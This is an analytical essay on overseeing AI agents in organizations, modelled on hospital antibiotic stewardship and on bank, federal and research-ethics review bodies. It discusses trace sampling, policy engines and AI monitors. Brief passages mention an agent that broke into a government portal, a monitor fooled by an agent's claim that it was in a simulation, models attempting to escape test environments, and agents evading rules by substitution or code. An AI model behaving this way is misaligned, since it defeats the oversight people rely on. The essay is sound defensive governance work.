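Suppose the hospital's billing agent sends its appeals to an insurer's agent, which refuses each one in a few seconds, and the hospital's agent rewrites it and tries again. Each agent's trace contains reasonable steps, but together the agents may have produced hundreds of pointless appeals and delayed a patient's treatment. The hospital can cap its own agent at three attempts. It can't change how the insurer's agent evaluates appeals, and it needs the insurer's help to find out how. The two organizations therefore need an agreement covering shared records, a contact on each side and a way to stop the exchange.

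On the open internet, an organization may have nobody to make an agreement with. Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, had not deployed the agent that broke in, so a committee overseeing the agency's own AI would have had no trace to review. The agency depended on OpenAI's warning, which went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. Although organizations can't oversee strangers' agents, they can make sure someone reads such warnings promptly.

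## How would a stewardship team review AI agents day to day?

A stewardship team for AI agents would spend most of its week reading a sample of traces and advising the departments that use the agents. It would also keep a register of approved agents. Software would hold the riskiest actions until a person approved them. This design is inferred from hospital evidence and recent guidance on agents, and no one has tested it.

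| In the hospital | For AI agents | Who does the daily work |
|---|---|---|
| Formulary | Register of approved agents, with the tools and data each may use | Stewardship team |
| Preauthorization | Approval before a new agent starts, and before any agent takes an irreversible action | The team for new agents, department staff for actions |
| Audit and feedback | Review of sampled traces, followed by advice to the department that owns the agent | Stewardship team |
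| Date for reviewing a treatment | Expiry date for an agent's permissions | The department, which has to apply for renewal |
| SAAR | Benchmark for comparing organizations | An outside body, which someone would have to set up |

### The register

A hospital formulary is easy to enforce because the pharmacy holds the drugs. Employees can often start an AI agent themselves, so a register of approved agents has little force unless the organization's systems check it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends regularly comparing the register with the agents that are actually running and denying access to any agent that isn't on it.

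Each entry also needs an owner. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, would link every agent to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Its rule of thumb is that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

An agent can also change after the committee approves it. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, suggest that the register store a hash, a short code computed from the agent's definition. If someone rewrites the agent's instructions or adds a tool, the code no longer matches, and the agent can't start a task until its owner registers it again. The code will still match if the provider updates the model but keeps the same name, because the definition on the hospital's side hasn't changed. The team therefore still needs to run its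 own routine tests and get notice of updates from the provider.

Agents that come built into other products are another problem. The drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, confines these agents to the vendor's own software by default, so they can't act across MSD's other systems. That seems a sensible starting point for a hospital too, because the committee can then approve wider access one agent at a time.

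The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would go further and limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this limit would rule out the hospital's billing agent, because it reads patient records. Many organizations will probably ignore this part of the guidance, which makes the other controls more important.

### Approval for new agents and irreversible actions

Dayos, a software company in IMDA's framework, shows how an organization might decide what needs approval. Before replacing its internal IT help desk software with an agent, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step.

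| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them without an engineer, with a biweekly audit of a sample |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer has to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

The case study reports that Dayos saved $121,000 a year in license fees, but it gives no error rates.

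Approvals can easily take up all of a team's time. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company analyzed 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by a customer's agent. It estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Suppose an organization's agents make 20,000 runs a week, each run being one task from start to finish, and take 20 actions per run:

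20,000 × 20 × 0.008 = 3,200 irreversible actions a week

At one minute each, approving them would take 53 hours. Nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, so the share could also be much higher in a billing office, where sending letters is the job. Department staff would therefore have to give most of these approvals, under rules the committee sets. The stewardship team would approve new agents and check how well staff were approving actions.

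People also approve fewer actions one by one as they get used to an agent. Among users of Anthropic's coding agent, new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the figures don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments, and interrupting an agent can't recall an email it has already sent.

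Users shouldn't be able to switch off approval for irreversible actions. The agent also shouldn't decide when it needs approval, a restriction the Australian Signals Directorate recommends too. Approval requests should be short and in plain language, because a tired manager will probably approve a page of computer logs without reading it.

### Permissions that expire

An expiry date on an agent's permissions is like a hospital's "antibiotic time out", but stricter, because the access ends unless someone renews it. Barnes-Jewish Hospital used the same principle when it limited first orders of some restricted drugs to a day's supply.

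The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, when the agent starts work. Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker later takes over a minor tool the agent uses and gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action appears under a trusted name.

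Two time limits would reduce this risk. Credentials for a sensitive action could expire when the task ends, so anyone who stole them would have little time to use them. The agent's place on the register could expire after, say, 90 days. To renew it, the department would report what the agent had done, which permissions it had used, and how the department had responded to the team's advice. Without this evidence, renewal could become a formality. Any permission that the agent hadn't used would lapse.

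### Reading a sample of traces

Suppose the organization with 20,000 runs a week has two reviewers. Each spends 30 hours a week reading traces, which leaves about 10 hours for talking to departments. That is close to the division of time among the Veterans Health Administration's stewardship pharmacists. If a trace takes 12 minutes:

2 reviewers × 30 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 12 minutes = 300 traces a week

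The reviewers would read 1.5% of the runs. Suppose also that 1 run in 1,000 breaks a rule, for example by putting one patient's test result in another patient's appeal. That makes 20 violations a week. If the reviewers choose traces at random, the chance that they see at least one is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^300 ≈ 26%

In most weeks they would find nothing, although the agents had broken rules 20 times.

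Now suppose that software screens all the runs first and flags 1,000 of them, and that these contain 80% of the violations, or 16. The reviewers read 300 of the flagged runs, chosen at random. Each violation has a 70% chance of being outside their sample, so the chance that they see at least one is roughly:

1 − 0.7^16 ≈ 99.7%

The team would find about five violations in a typical week, compared with about one every three weeks from reading traces purely at random. About 295 of the 300 flagged traces would still be false alarms, so boredom would be a danger.

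The 12 minutes per trace is only an assumption. Kaptein and colleagues have seen agents take from a handful to thousands of steps on a task, and nobody can properly read thousands of steps in 12 minutes. The workload is also heavy by hospital standards. Two people would read 60 traces a day, whereas most stewardship programs in the 2016 survey gave feedback on no more than 15 patients a day. Most traces wouldn't need feedback, though, so the gap is smaller than it looks.

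A reviewer who finds the misplaced test result calls the billing manager and might suggest that the agent open only one patient's record per run. The manager accepts the advice or records a reason for declining, and the reviewer checks the following week's traces to see whether the problem has stopped.

This kind of advice could have more effect than it does in hospitals. A pharmacist's advice usually reaches one doctor at a time, but a change the billing manager makes to the agent's settings affects every later run. Bad advice would also affect every later run, so the department should test a change on old cases first.

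If the team finds a serious problem with an agent, it should also be able to pause the agent until the committee can consider the problem. The team has less reason to defer to an agent than to a doctor. Pausing an agent that schedules urgent surgery could hurt people, though, so its department would need a plan for doing the work by hand.

### What if the screen is worse?

If the screen still flags 1,000 runs but catches fewer of the violations, the reviewers' chance of seeing at least one falls slowly at first:

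| Share of violations the screen catches | Violations among the flagged runs | Chance that 300 reviews include at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | Over 99% |
| 40% | 8 | 94% |
| 20% | 4 | 76% |
| 10% | 2 | 51% |

More false alarms similarly lower the chance, to about 63% if the screen has to flag 5,000 runs to catch the same 16 violations.

However, a team could easily find at least one violation every week without learning what the screen misses. In the original example, the screen misses four violations a week. If they are all of one kind, such as appeals that exaggerate a diagnosis, reviewers who read only flagged runs will never see that kind. Their reports would show plenty of violations found and corrected, and the committee would have no reason to suspect that others were being missed.

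Some random sampling therefore has to continue. The reviewers might read 200 flagged traces and 100 drawn at random from all 20,000 runs. They would still have about a 97% chance of seeing a violation among the flagged traces. Each week, the random traces would have only a 2% chance of including a violation that the screen had missed, but over a year the chance would be about 65%.

If reviewers read 5,200 randomly chosen traces over a year and found no violations that the screen had missed, the screen could still be missing nearly 12 violations a week. (With no cases in *n* trials, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.) A team worried about one kind of rare violation would do better to plant examples of it in test runs and check whether the screen catches them.

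### Comparing organizations

The random sample could also provide the data for an equivalent of the SAAR:

benchmark ratio = violations found in random review ÷ violations predicted for organizations with similar agents and tasks

No organization could calculate the bottom half by itself. Many organizations would have to agree on what counts as a run and as a violation, sample the same way, and send their results to a body they trusted. That body would then have to adjust for the kind of work each agent does, because an agent that pays invoices has more opportunities to do harm than one that summarizes meetings.

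Providers see many organizations' agents, but they can't easily review them alone. Anthropic says it can't reliably link a customer's separate requests into one agent's session and can't see whether a person checks the results later. The organizations using the agents have that information.

Small numbers would make the ratio unreliable. If an organization were predicted to find 5 violations in a year of random reading, chance alone would produce 8 or more about 13% of the time. Its ratio would then be at least 1.6, which sounds alarming. A team that overlooked violations would also get a better score, so the outside body would need to re-read some traces from each organization. The SAAR never required this because hospitals simply count doses.

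### Do agents act too often for a separate team?

The main objection to this whole design comes from *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025). The paper uses interviews with six officials at six German agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal) about how the agencies oversee digital projects.

Separate units there handle data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and can often veto a project. Project teams consult them at particular points, such as when a project starts or a new kind of data is introduced. After approval, oversight mostly stops. Only one official knew of a body in their agency with formal authority over AI.

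Schmitz and colleagues argue that this arrangement will not work for agents. An agent produces events all day, and communication between the people doing the work and the people overseeing it is already too burdensome to be practical. They conclude that much of the oversight has to move into the departments that use the agents.

Six interviews are not much evidence, especially as the officials had all taken an AI course that the first author coordinated. The interviews also covered digital projects in general, so the conclusion about agents is partly a prediction. But the arithmetic supports that conclusion, because two people reading 300 of 20,000 traces can't supervise agents the way a ward doctor supervises a patient's treatment.

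The objection applies most strongly to a committee that meets every three months to approve new projects, which the German agencies already have. A stewardship team works every day without waiting to be asked, which answers the complaint that oversight stops after approval. But it still can't keep up with the volume of runs, because doubling the team would only raise the share it reads from 1.5% to 3%.

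So departments need to supervise their own agents. The billing staff should approve appeals, because they know what a good appeal looks like. But the officials said staff outside digital units had few digital skills, already had heavy workloads, and saw any extra duty as a burden. If nobody gives them time to supervise, they will probably approve the agents' work without checking it.

Schmitz and colleagues would still keep some central oversight, because agents may influence the judgment of the workers who oversee them. Officials also reported better results where experts from oversight units sat on a project's steering team. A stewardship team could work the same way, with each reviewer attached to a few departments and reporting to the committee.

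### Rules that check every action

Software can check all 20,000 runs, which neither the team nor the departments can do. Kaptein and colleagues propose a "policy engine", a program between the agent and its tools that evaluates each action before it happens. Like the INSPIRE prompts, it works at the moment of the decision.

Each rule is based on four things: which agent is acting, what it has done so far in this run, what it is about to do, and what the organization's other agents have done. Including the agent's earlier actions in the run is the main advance over ordinary permissions. The billing agent needs permission to read records and to send letters, so permissions alone can't stop it from sending the wrong patient's record. A rule could hold any letter the agent tries to send after opening a second patient's record in the same run.

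In the full version, each rule gives a probability between 0 and 1 that the action would break it. The engine then combines them:

chance of breaking at least one rule = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The engine lets the action through, pauses it for a person, or blocks it and ends the task, depending on the total. The formula can make an action look dangerous even when no single rule gives a high chance. If ten rules each give a 5% chance, the total is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Kaptein and colleagues therefore recommend running each new rule for a while without letting it block anything, much as a hospital runs a new model silently.

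The probabilities are also not yet calibrated. A score of 0.7 should mean that 7 in 10 such actions turn out to be violations, but checking that requires many traces that people have already judged. In the example above, the team's reviews would produce 15,600 judged traces a year, including about 170 violations. That is enough to test a few common rules but not nearly enough to test dozens. Until the probabilities can be checked, simple yes-or-no rules are safer, and most of the rules that organizations need are of this kind.

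Other limits are harder to fix:

- An agent that can write and run its own code may find a way around the engine.
- If a provider hosts the agent and shares only its logs, the rules can find violations afterwards but can't prevent them.
- If the engine breaks down, either every agent stops or every agent runs unchecked.

Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge these problems and report no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company building such an engine, so their case for needing one deserves some caution. Their basic point about sequences of actions is still correct, because checking each action separately cannot reveal a violation that depends on two of them.

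### AI that reviews AI

The screen in the sampling example would probably be another AI model, because fixed rules can't detect an exaggerated diagnosis. AI companies already review their own agents this way and have found that it can handle the volume. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, a simple first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, passed 9.2 million (about 2%) to its model Claude for review. The search found all four serious incidents the company already knew about, and no others as serious.

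Over five months, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents checked tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by deliberate tests, according to the trade outlet SecurityBrief New Zealand. At that rate, an organization with 20,000 runs a week would get about one alert a week or fewer, and two reviewers could easily read them all. But a low alert rate doesn't show that the monitor catches most problems. OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every case employees had reported separately, but employees report only what they notice.

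A screen can also miss incidents because it never receives the relevant traces. An earlier search at Anthropic overlooked a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident, which the company found only later, while gathering records for an outside investigator. The team should therefore check that every agent on the register is sending its traces.

In the second failure, one type of monitor would have missed an incident because it accepted the agent's reasoning that its surroundings were only a simulation. When the company showed separate copies of the same model the results of individual actions, without what came before, the copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. A deployer could try the same approach by having one model review the whole trace and another review only the actions and their results. A human reviewer would then read the cases where the two disagreed.

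Some companies also let AI approve or block actions before they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks models' attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, uses a classifier for only a small share of actions because fixed lists and isolated environments handle many of the others. When Cursor ran the same case ten times, the classifier sometimes allowed it six times and blocked it four. A vague policy was usually the cause of this inconsistency.

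Stewardship teams could use that test too. If two reviewers often disagree about whether a trace breaks a rule, the committee should rewrite the rule before anyone blames the department for breaking it.

### How staff and agents could get around the system

Doctors found ways around antibiotic rules, and people who use agents will probably do the same. The table lists the most likely problems and a measure that could reveal each one. The hospital evidence suggests these problems, but nobody has tested the proposed measures in this setting.

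| Problem | Possible form with agents | Measure that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the reviewer | Staff use an agent that isn't on the register | Anonymous survey, compared with the register and network logs |
| Relabeling | A department calls a risky task routine | Reviewers assign the risk level themselves, without seeing the label |
| Delay | Departments give up on a request, or never make it | Waiting times, and the number of requests that departments withdraw or cut down |
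| Automatic approval | Staff approve everything | Share of requests refused, time spent on each, and planted test cases |
| Substitution | An agent blocked from one action achieves the same result with another | Use of the likely alternatives before and after a new rule |

Unapproved use is the hardest to detect. Systems that deny access to unregistered agents will stop someone from connecting one to the patient database, but they won't stop an employee from copying a document into a personal AI account on a phone. The most practical check may be to survey employees. They might be as frank about AI as the North Carolina clinicians were about avoiding the pharmacist, if the survey were anonymous and the answers led to better approved tools rather than punishment.

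Relabeling can happen even when no employee is dishonest. Dayos lets its agent handle access requests alone but forbids it to change permissions, and a request to open a restricted folder could plausibly count as either. The agent decides how to handle each request, so if it misreads one, it could make a change that the rule forbids. The company's audits rightly check the agent's reasoning about how to classify requests. A committee should also be suspicious if the share of "routine" work jumps in the month that a new rule begins, as recorded infections did at one hospital.

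IMDA suggests that a low rate of refusals, or very fast decisions, may mean that people are approving without thinking. Either could also mean that the agent is good at its job. The team can distinguish between these explanations by planting deliberately flawed appeals. If the billing manager approves 99% of all appeals but refuses nine of the ten flawed ones, the manager is paying attention. The team should plant them in a copy of the system or make sure that nobody can send them.

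Delay is partly the team's own fault, and it can cause the other problems. Some of the German officials reported scaling back their projects before showing them to the oversight units, because approval often took several slow rounds of changes. A committee that looked only at its average approval time would miss this, because the average leaves out projects that nobody proposed. It could ask departments once a year what they had decided not to propose, and compare unapproved use in departments that waited a week with those that waited three months. If the departments that waited longer had much more unapproved use, hiring another reviewer might help more than writing a stricter rule.

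## Do other in-house oversight bodies offer a better model?

The three in-house bodies most like stewardship committees have no better evidence behind them, but each has a safeguard that stewardship lacks. In banks, people with no stake in a model test it. US federal agencies have to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet minimum requirements. An institution's leaders can't approve a study that a research ethics board has refused.

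| | Stewardship program | Bank model validators | Federal AI governance boards | Research ethics boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | Hospital leaders | Bank management, under the board of directors | Agency leaders | The institution, with at least one outside member |
| Can they stop a use? | They can refuse restricted drugs but rarely override a doctor later | Yes, under the 2011 guidance | The agency has to stop non-compliant uses, unless it grants a waiver | Yes |
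| Who does the work? | Pharmacists and physicians, often part-time | Technical specialists | Senior officials and a chief AI officer | At least five members, mostly part-time |
| Who checks them from outside? | Accreditors and Medicare's regulator | Bank examiners | The White House budget office and Congress's auditors | Federal health agencies |
| What is the best evidence? | Randomized trials of interventions | Regulators' experience | Audits of compliance | Studies of consistency |

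### Independent validation in banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to price investments and to estimate how much they could lose. In April 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on controlling the risk that a model misleads a bank. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known in banking by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, describes two dangers: a model can be wrong, or a bank can use a sound model for a job it doesn't suit.

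Their guiding principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. This takes incentives, competence and influence. A junior analyst who finds a mistake in a star trader's model has the competence and may have no incentive to keep quiet, but lacks influence if the trader can ignore the finding.

Validation is the main way to provide this challenge. The validators should generally be people who neither built the model nor use it, and who don't gain or lose by the result. They do three things:

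1. They examine whether the design, data and assumptions make sense.
2. They monitor the model in use, partly by comparing it with other models.
3. They compare its predictions with what happened, such as how many borrowers defaulted.

If validators find serious flaws in a model, the bank should restrict it tightly or reject it. The staff who control model risk should have authority to limit a model's use. They can allow its use before validation is complete, but only temporarily and with limits.

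The regulators also suggest checking whether validators have any influence by looking for actual cases where the bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of their findings. An AI committee could likewise count the times its own findings changed an AI system or how the organization used it.

Another idea from bank oversight would work well for agents. When staff override a model, the bank should record why and check whether the overrides did better than the model. If a hospital's billing staff keep rewriting an agent's appeals, and insurers accept the rewritten ones more often, the agent probably needs fixing.

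The Federal Reserve and OCC warn against relying on a model's users to find its faults, because people are less likely to question an error that benefits them. For example, a billing manager will notice when an AI agent bills too little, but may not look hard when it bills too much. Internal auditors check the work of the people who validate the model, and an auditor who has helped with validation can't judge the overall system.

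### Models that banks buy

The 2011 guidance applied the same principles to licensed models, even when the vendor keeps the code secret. The vendor should explain the design, supply test results and disclose where the product may fail. The bank then validates its own use of the model. It can change the inputs slightly to see whether the answers change sensibly, compare the answers with another model's, and track results among its own customers. It should also have a plan in case the vendor withdraws the model.

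This is close to the local validation that a deployer of AI needs, and regulators expected banks to do it nine years before anyone proposed algorithmic stewardship. But it depends on the vendor's cooperation. The regulators addressed the guidance to banks, not vendors, and a small bank with little bargaining power might get marketing material instead of test results.

### What changed in 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7 on April 17. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and the validation of vendors' products but is much less demanding than SR 11-7.

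| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it is meant for | All, with less work for small banks | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Consequence of ignoring it | Regulators expected all banks to follow its principles | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Reviewers' power | Explicit authority to restrict a model | Enough standing and influence to bring about changes |
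| Plan for losing a vendor's model | Expected | Not mentioned |
| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Regulators can still act if poor control of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. But a validator who wants to stop a profitable model now has less official support.

Banks had lobbied for a lighter approach, and in October 2025 the trade group CBA (2025) asked the government for one that was "risk-based and innovation-centric". *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, makes the case for the change well. It explains that the old guidance covered the risk of using bad models, and the new guidance adds the risk of not using models. That added risk is real, because a bank that takes a year to approve a better fraud detector leaves its customers exposed for that year to fraud that the detector would have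 caught.

The exclusion of generative AI and agents is harder to defend, because banks need advice on these most. The regulators excluded them because the technology is new and changing quickly. They told banks to use their existing risk management as a guide, and in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) they promised to ask for information about AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concludes that bankers will have to work out for themselves how to handle agents.

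### Validating an agent in a bank

The old method never fitted generative AI very well. In 2011 the regulators defined a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, such as a probability of default. An agent that reads a customer's complaint about a card charge, questions the shop and decides on a refund doesn't produce a single number that can be compared with the outcome.

Much of the method still carries over. In this invented case, validators could give the agent old complaints and compare its refunds with those of experienced staff. They could change a customer's name or the order of the documents, neither of which should affect the refund. They could also check how many customers appealed and won. It would be much harder to judge whether the design is sound, because the bank cannot explain why the model inside the agent reaches a particular answer, and the provider largely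 cannot either. The validators would therefore have to rely more on limits, such as requiring a person's approval for refunds over $500.

Bank regulators have started to fill the gap. By June 2026, examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners.

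On November 4 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The framework covers ordinary AI despite its name. A presidential order in September had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

In the framework, the OCC (2026) ties the strength of controls to the harm a failure could cause, rather than to how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may need more oversight than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists steps a bank might take, including keeping a complete inventory, requiring approval at important stages, and specifying when to suspend an agent. The law firm notes that none of this is enforceable.

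The outside check therefore depends on how willing and able examiners are to press banks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some of the tools. But the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has warned that recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize a bank could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

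There seems to be no controlled evidence that independent validation prevents losses. The regulators based the 2011 guidance on their own and the industry's experience. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's reviewers approved a new model for estimating how much a trading unit could lose. The unit lost about $6 billion that year. The bank's own 2013 report found that the review had not been rigorous enough and that the model contained a calculation error that understated the risk. The reviewers had the power to refuse the model, but that power did not ensure a rigorous review.

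### Federal agencies' AI boards

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which governs how US agencies use AI. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace this memorandum and its predecessor under President Biden to the same decade of advocacy. Both set minimum practices that agencies must have in place before using certain AI, so the basic requirement survived a change of administration.

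Each agency had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer, and the larger ones had 90 days to convene an AI governance board, according to Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*. The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. For these uses, as summarized by the National Law Review and ML Strategies (2025), an agency must:

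- test the AI before deployment
- assess its likely impact, including on privacy and civil rights
- monitor its performance and any harm
- train the people who oversee it and let them intervene
- offer people affected by its decisions a remedy or appeal

If a use doesn't comply, the agency has to pause or end it unless the use has a waiver, which the agency must report to OMB and disclose to the public with reasons. This reverses the usual burden, since someone has to justify continuing the use rather than stopping it. Agencies had 365 days to document their compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, so the deadline fell in early April 2026.

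The weakness is that the official responsible for promoting AI can also exempt it from the rules. The chief AI officer can grant a waiver if a requirement would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical work, but the White House also wants these officers to be "change agents and AI advocates", as MeriTalk reports. Publishing the waivers is a partial safeguard, but only if somebody reads them.

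Agencies also decide which of their AI uses count as high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that using AI to help evaluate job applicants probably doesn't require the extra precautions, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That may be correct if recruiters read every application. But if software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, the software has in effect rejected the other 480.

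The evidence on compliance is patchy. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the Small Business Administration was "not consistently" following the reporting rules, FedScoop reports. The agency first published its list of AI uses in March 2026, although a 2022 law had required one every year. Agencies' reported use of AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to the GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The GAO also found that selected agencies weren't systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases (FedScoop, *Agencies fall short on documenting AI acquisition best practices, GAO says*).

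One agency's late inventory doesn't show that other agencies ignore the rules. But even an inventory finished on time shows only that an agency has counted its AI. A list of the uses that agencies had stopped, and what happened afterwards, would be better evidence.

### Research ethics boards

In the United States, research on people usually needs approval from an institutional review board, the American name for a research ethics board. Federal rules require at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. The board can reject a study, require changes, or suspend one that causes unexpected serious harm. The institution's leaders can veto a study the board has approved, but can't approve one it has rejected. None of the other bodies is as well protected from management.

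Boards often reach different decisions about similar studies, though. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) examined 43 studies of US boards. It found that boards varied in how they interpreted federal rules, how long they took and what changes they required, even when reviewing the same study for different hospitals. Some variation is reasonable because local patients and customs differ, but a change of location alone doesn't make a study riskier.

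In a 2009 undercover test, GAO investigators sent three commercial review boards a proposal to test a fictitious surgical gel on patients. Two boards rejected it as unsafe, and the third approved it.

It is also unclear how well the boards protect people. Abbott and Grady found plenty of research on procedures but very little on whether review prevented harm. In *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), GAO recommended that the government work with experts on ways to measure the boards' effectiveness. It also found that the Food and Drug Administration averaged 133 inspections a year and the health department's research protection office did three or four routine ones. With about 2,300 boards, that is enough to inspect each one about once every 17 years.

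Despite these findings, the boards may be useful, mainly by discouraging researchers from proposing dangerous studies, an effect nobody can count. But the lack of outcome measures after decades of required review is a warning for AI committees, which could easily end up counting approvals too.

### Is stewardship too deferential?

The first argument against using stewardship as a model for AI oversight is financial. Hospital leaders usually have a financial reason to support antibiotic stewardship, because using fewer drugs saves money. Companies that deploy AI often have a financial reason to resist oversight. If a company has replaced four clerks with an agent, a reviewer who wants to pause the agent is asking management to give up the savings and find four people to do the work. The same management sets the reviewer's budget and decides who gets promoted.

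Antibiotic teams got by mostly on advice, but they were advising doctors who had a professional duty to the patient and nothing to gain personally from using more vancomycin. A department head with a savings target is less receptive. This difference is probably the strongest reason not to copy stewardship unchanged.

The case against heavier approval bodies is also strong. They mostly judge plans, and an agent's behavior can depart from the plan within a day. They are slow, too. Suppose a provider updates a model every month and each new approval takes three weeks:

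12 updates × 3 weeks = 36 weeks a year

The organization would spend more than two-thirds of the year waiting to use the latest version. Keeping an older version avoids interruptions but delays any safety fixes.

Delay also encourages departments to avoid oversight, and as the Core Elements showed, it is easier to require paperwork than good decisions.

On balance, the objection about independence matters more for the few uses that could badly hurt someone, and the objection about delay matters more for the rest. An organization can treat a payment agent differently from a meeting summarizer. The OCC's principle of matching controls to consequences is the best way to separate them, as long as the department that wants the agent doesn't choose its category.

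### Which features to combine

Stewardship's daily review and advice should remain the core, because it is the part with the most evidence and the only one that regularly examines individual decisions. An organization could add five things from the other bodies:

| Feature | Source | How it could work for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers with no stake | Banks | The team reports to the chief risk officer or a committee of the board, not to the executive in charge of adopting AI |
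| Stopping by default | Federal agencies | A high-consequence agent that misses a required test stops until it passes |
| Waivers on the record | Federal agencies | A named executive signs each waiver, which expires after, say, 60 days |
| An outside member | Research ethics boards | The committee includes someone who doesn't work for the organization, such as a patient or customer |
| A check on the reviewers | Banks | Internal auditors re-read a sample of traces and look for decisions that changed because of a review |

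The hardest choice is whether management should be able to overrule the committee. Research ethics boards can make the final decision because a study exposes people to risk partly for the benefit of others, and postponing one rarely causes an emergency. Stopping a hospital's scheduling agent, however, could harm patients the same day. A reasonable compromise is to let the chief executive overrule the committee, but only in writing, with the reasons sent to the board of directors and the outside member. Executives would still sometimes overrule the committee when they shouldn't, but they would be on record as responsible for the decision.

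Independent reviewers also tend to know less about the work they review. The bank regulators acknowledged in 2011 that developers and users do some validation work best, as long as an independent person reviews it critically. A reviewer who never visits the billing office won't know that one insurer always rejects the first appeal, and may mistake a sensible second appeal for a fault. Reviewers can spend most of their time with departments while someone outside those departments sets their pay.

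Small organizations can't staff all of this. A 50-bed hospital may have no internal auditor and no technical staff beyond those who help run its AI. It could pay another hospital or a shared network to review its high-consequence agents once a year. Research ethics has moved in that direction. Since 2020, federal rules have required most federally funded studies at several US sites to use a single review board, which avoids having 20 boards review the same study and reach different conclusions.
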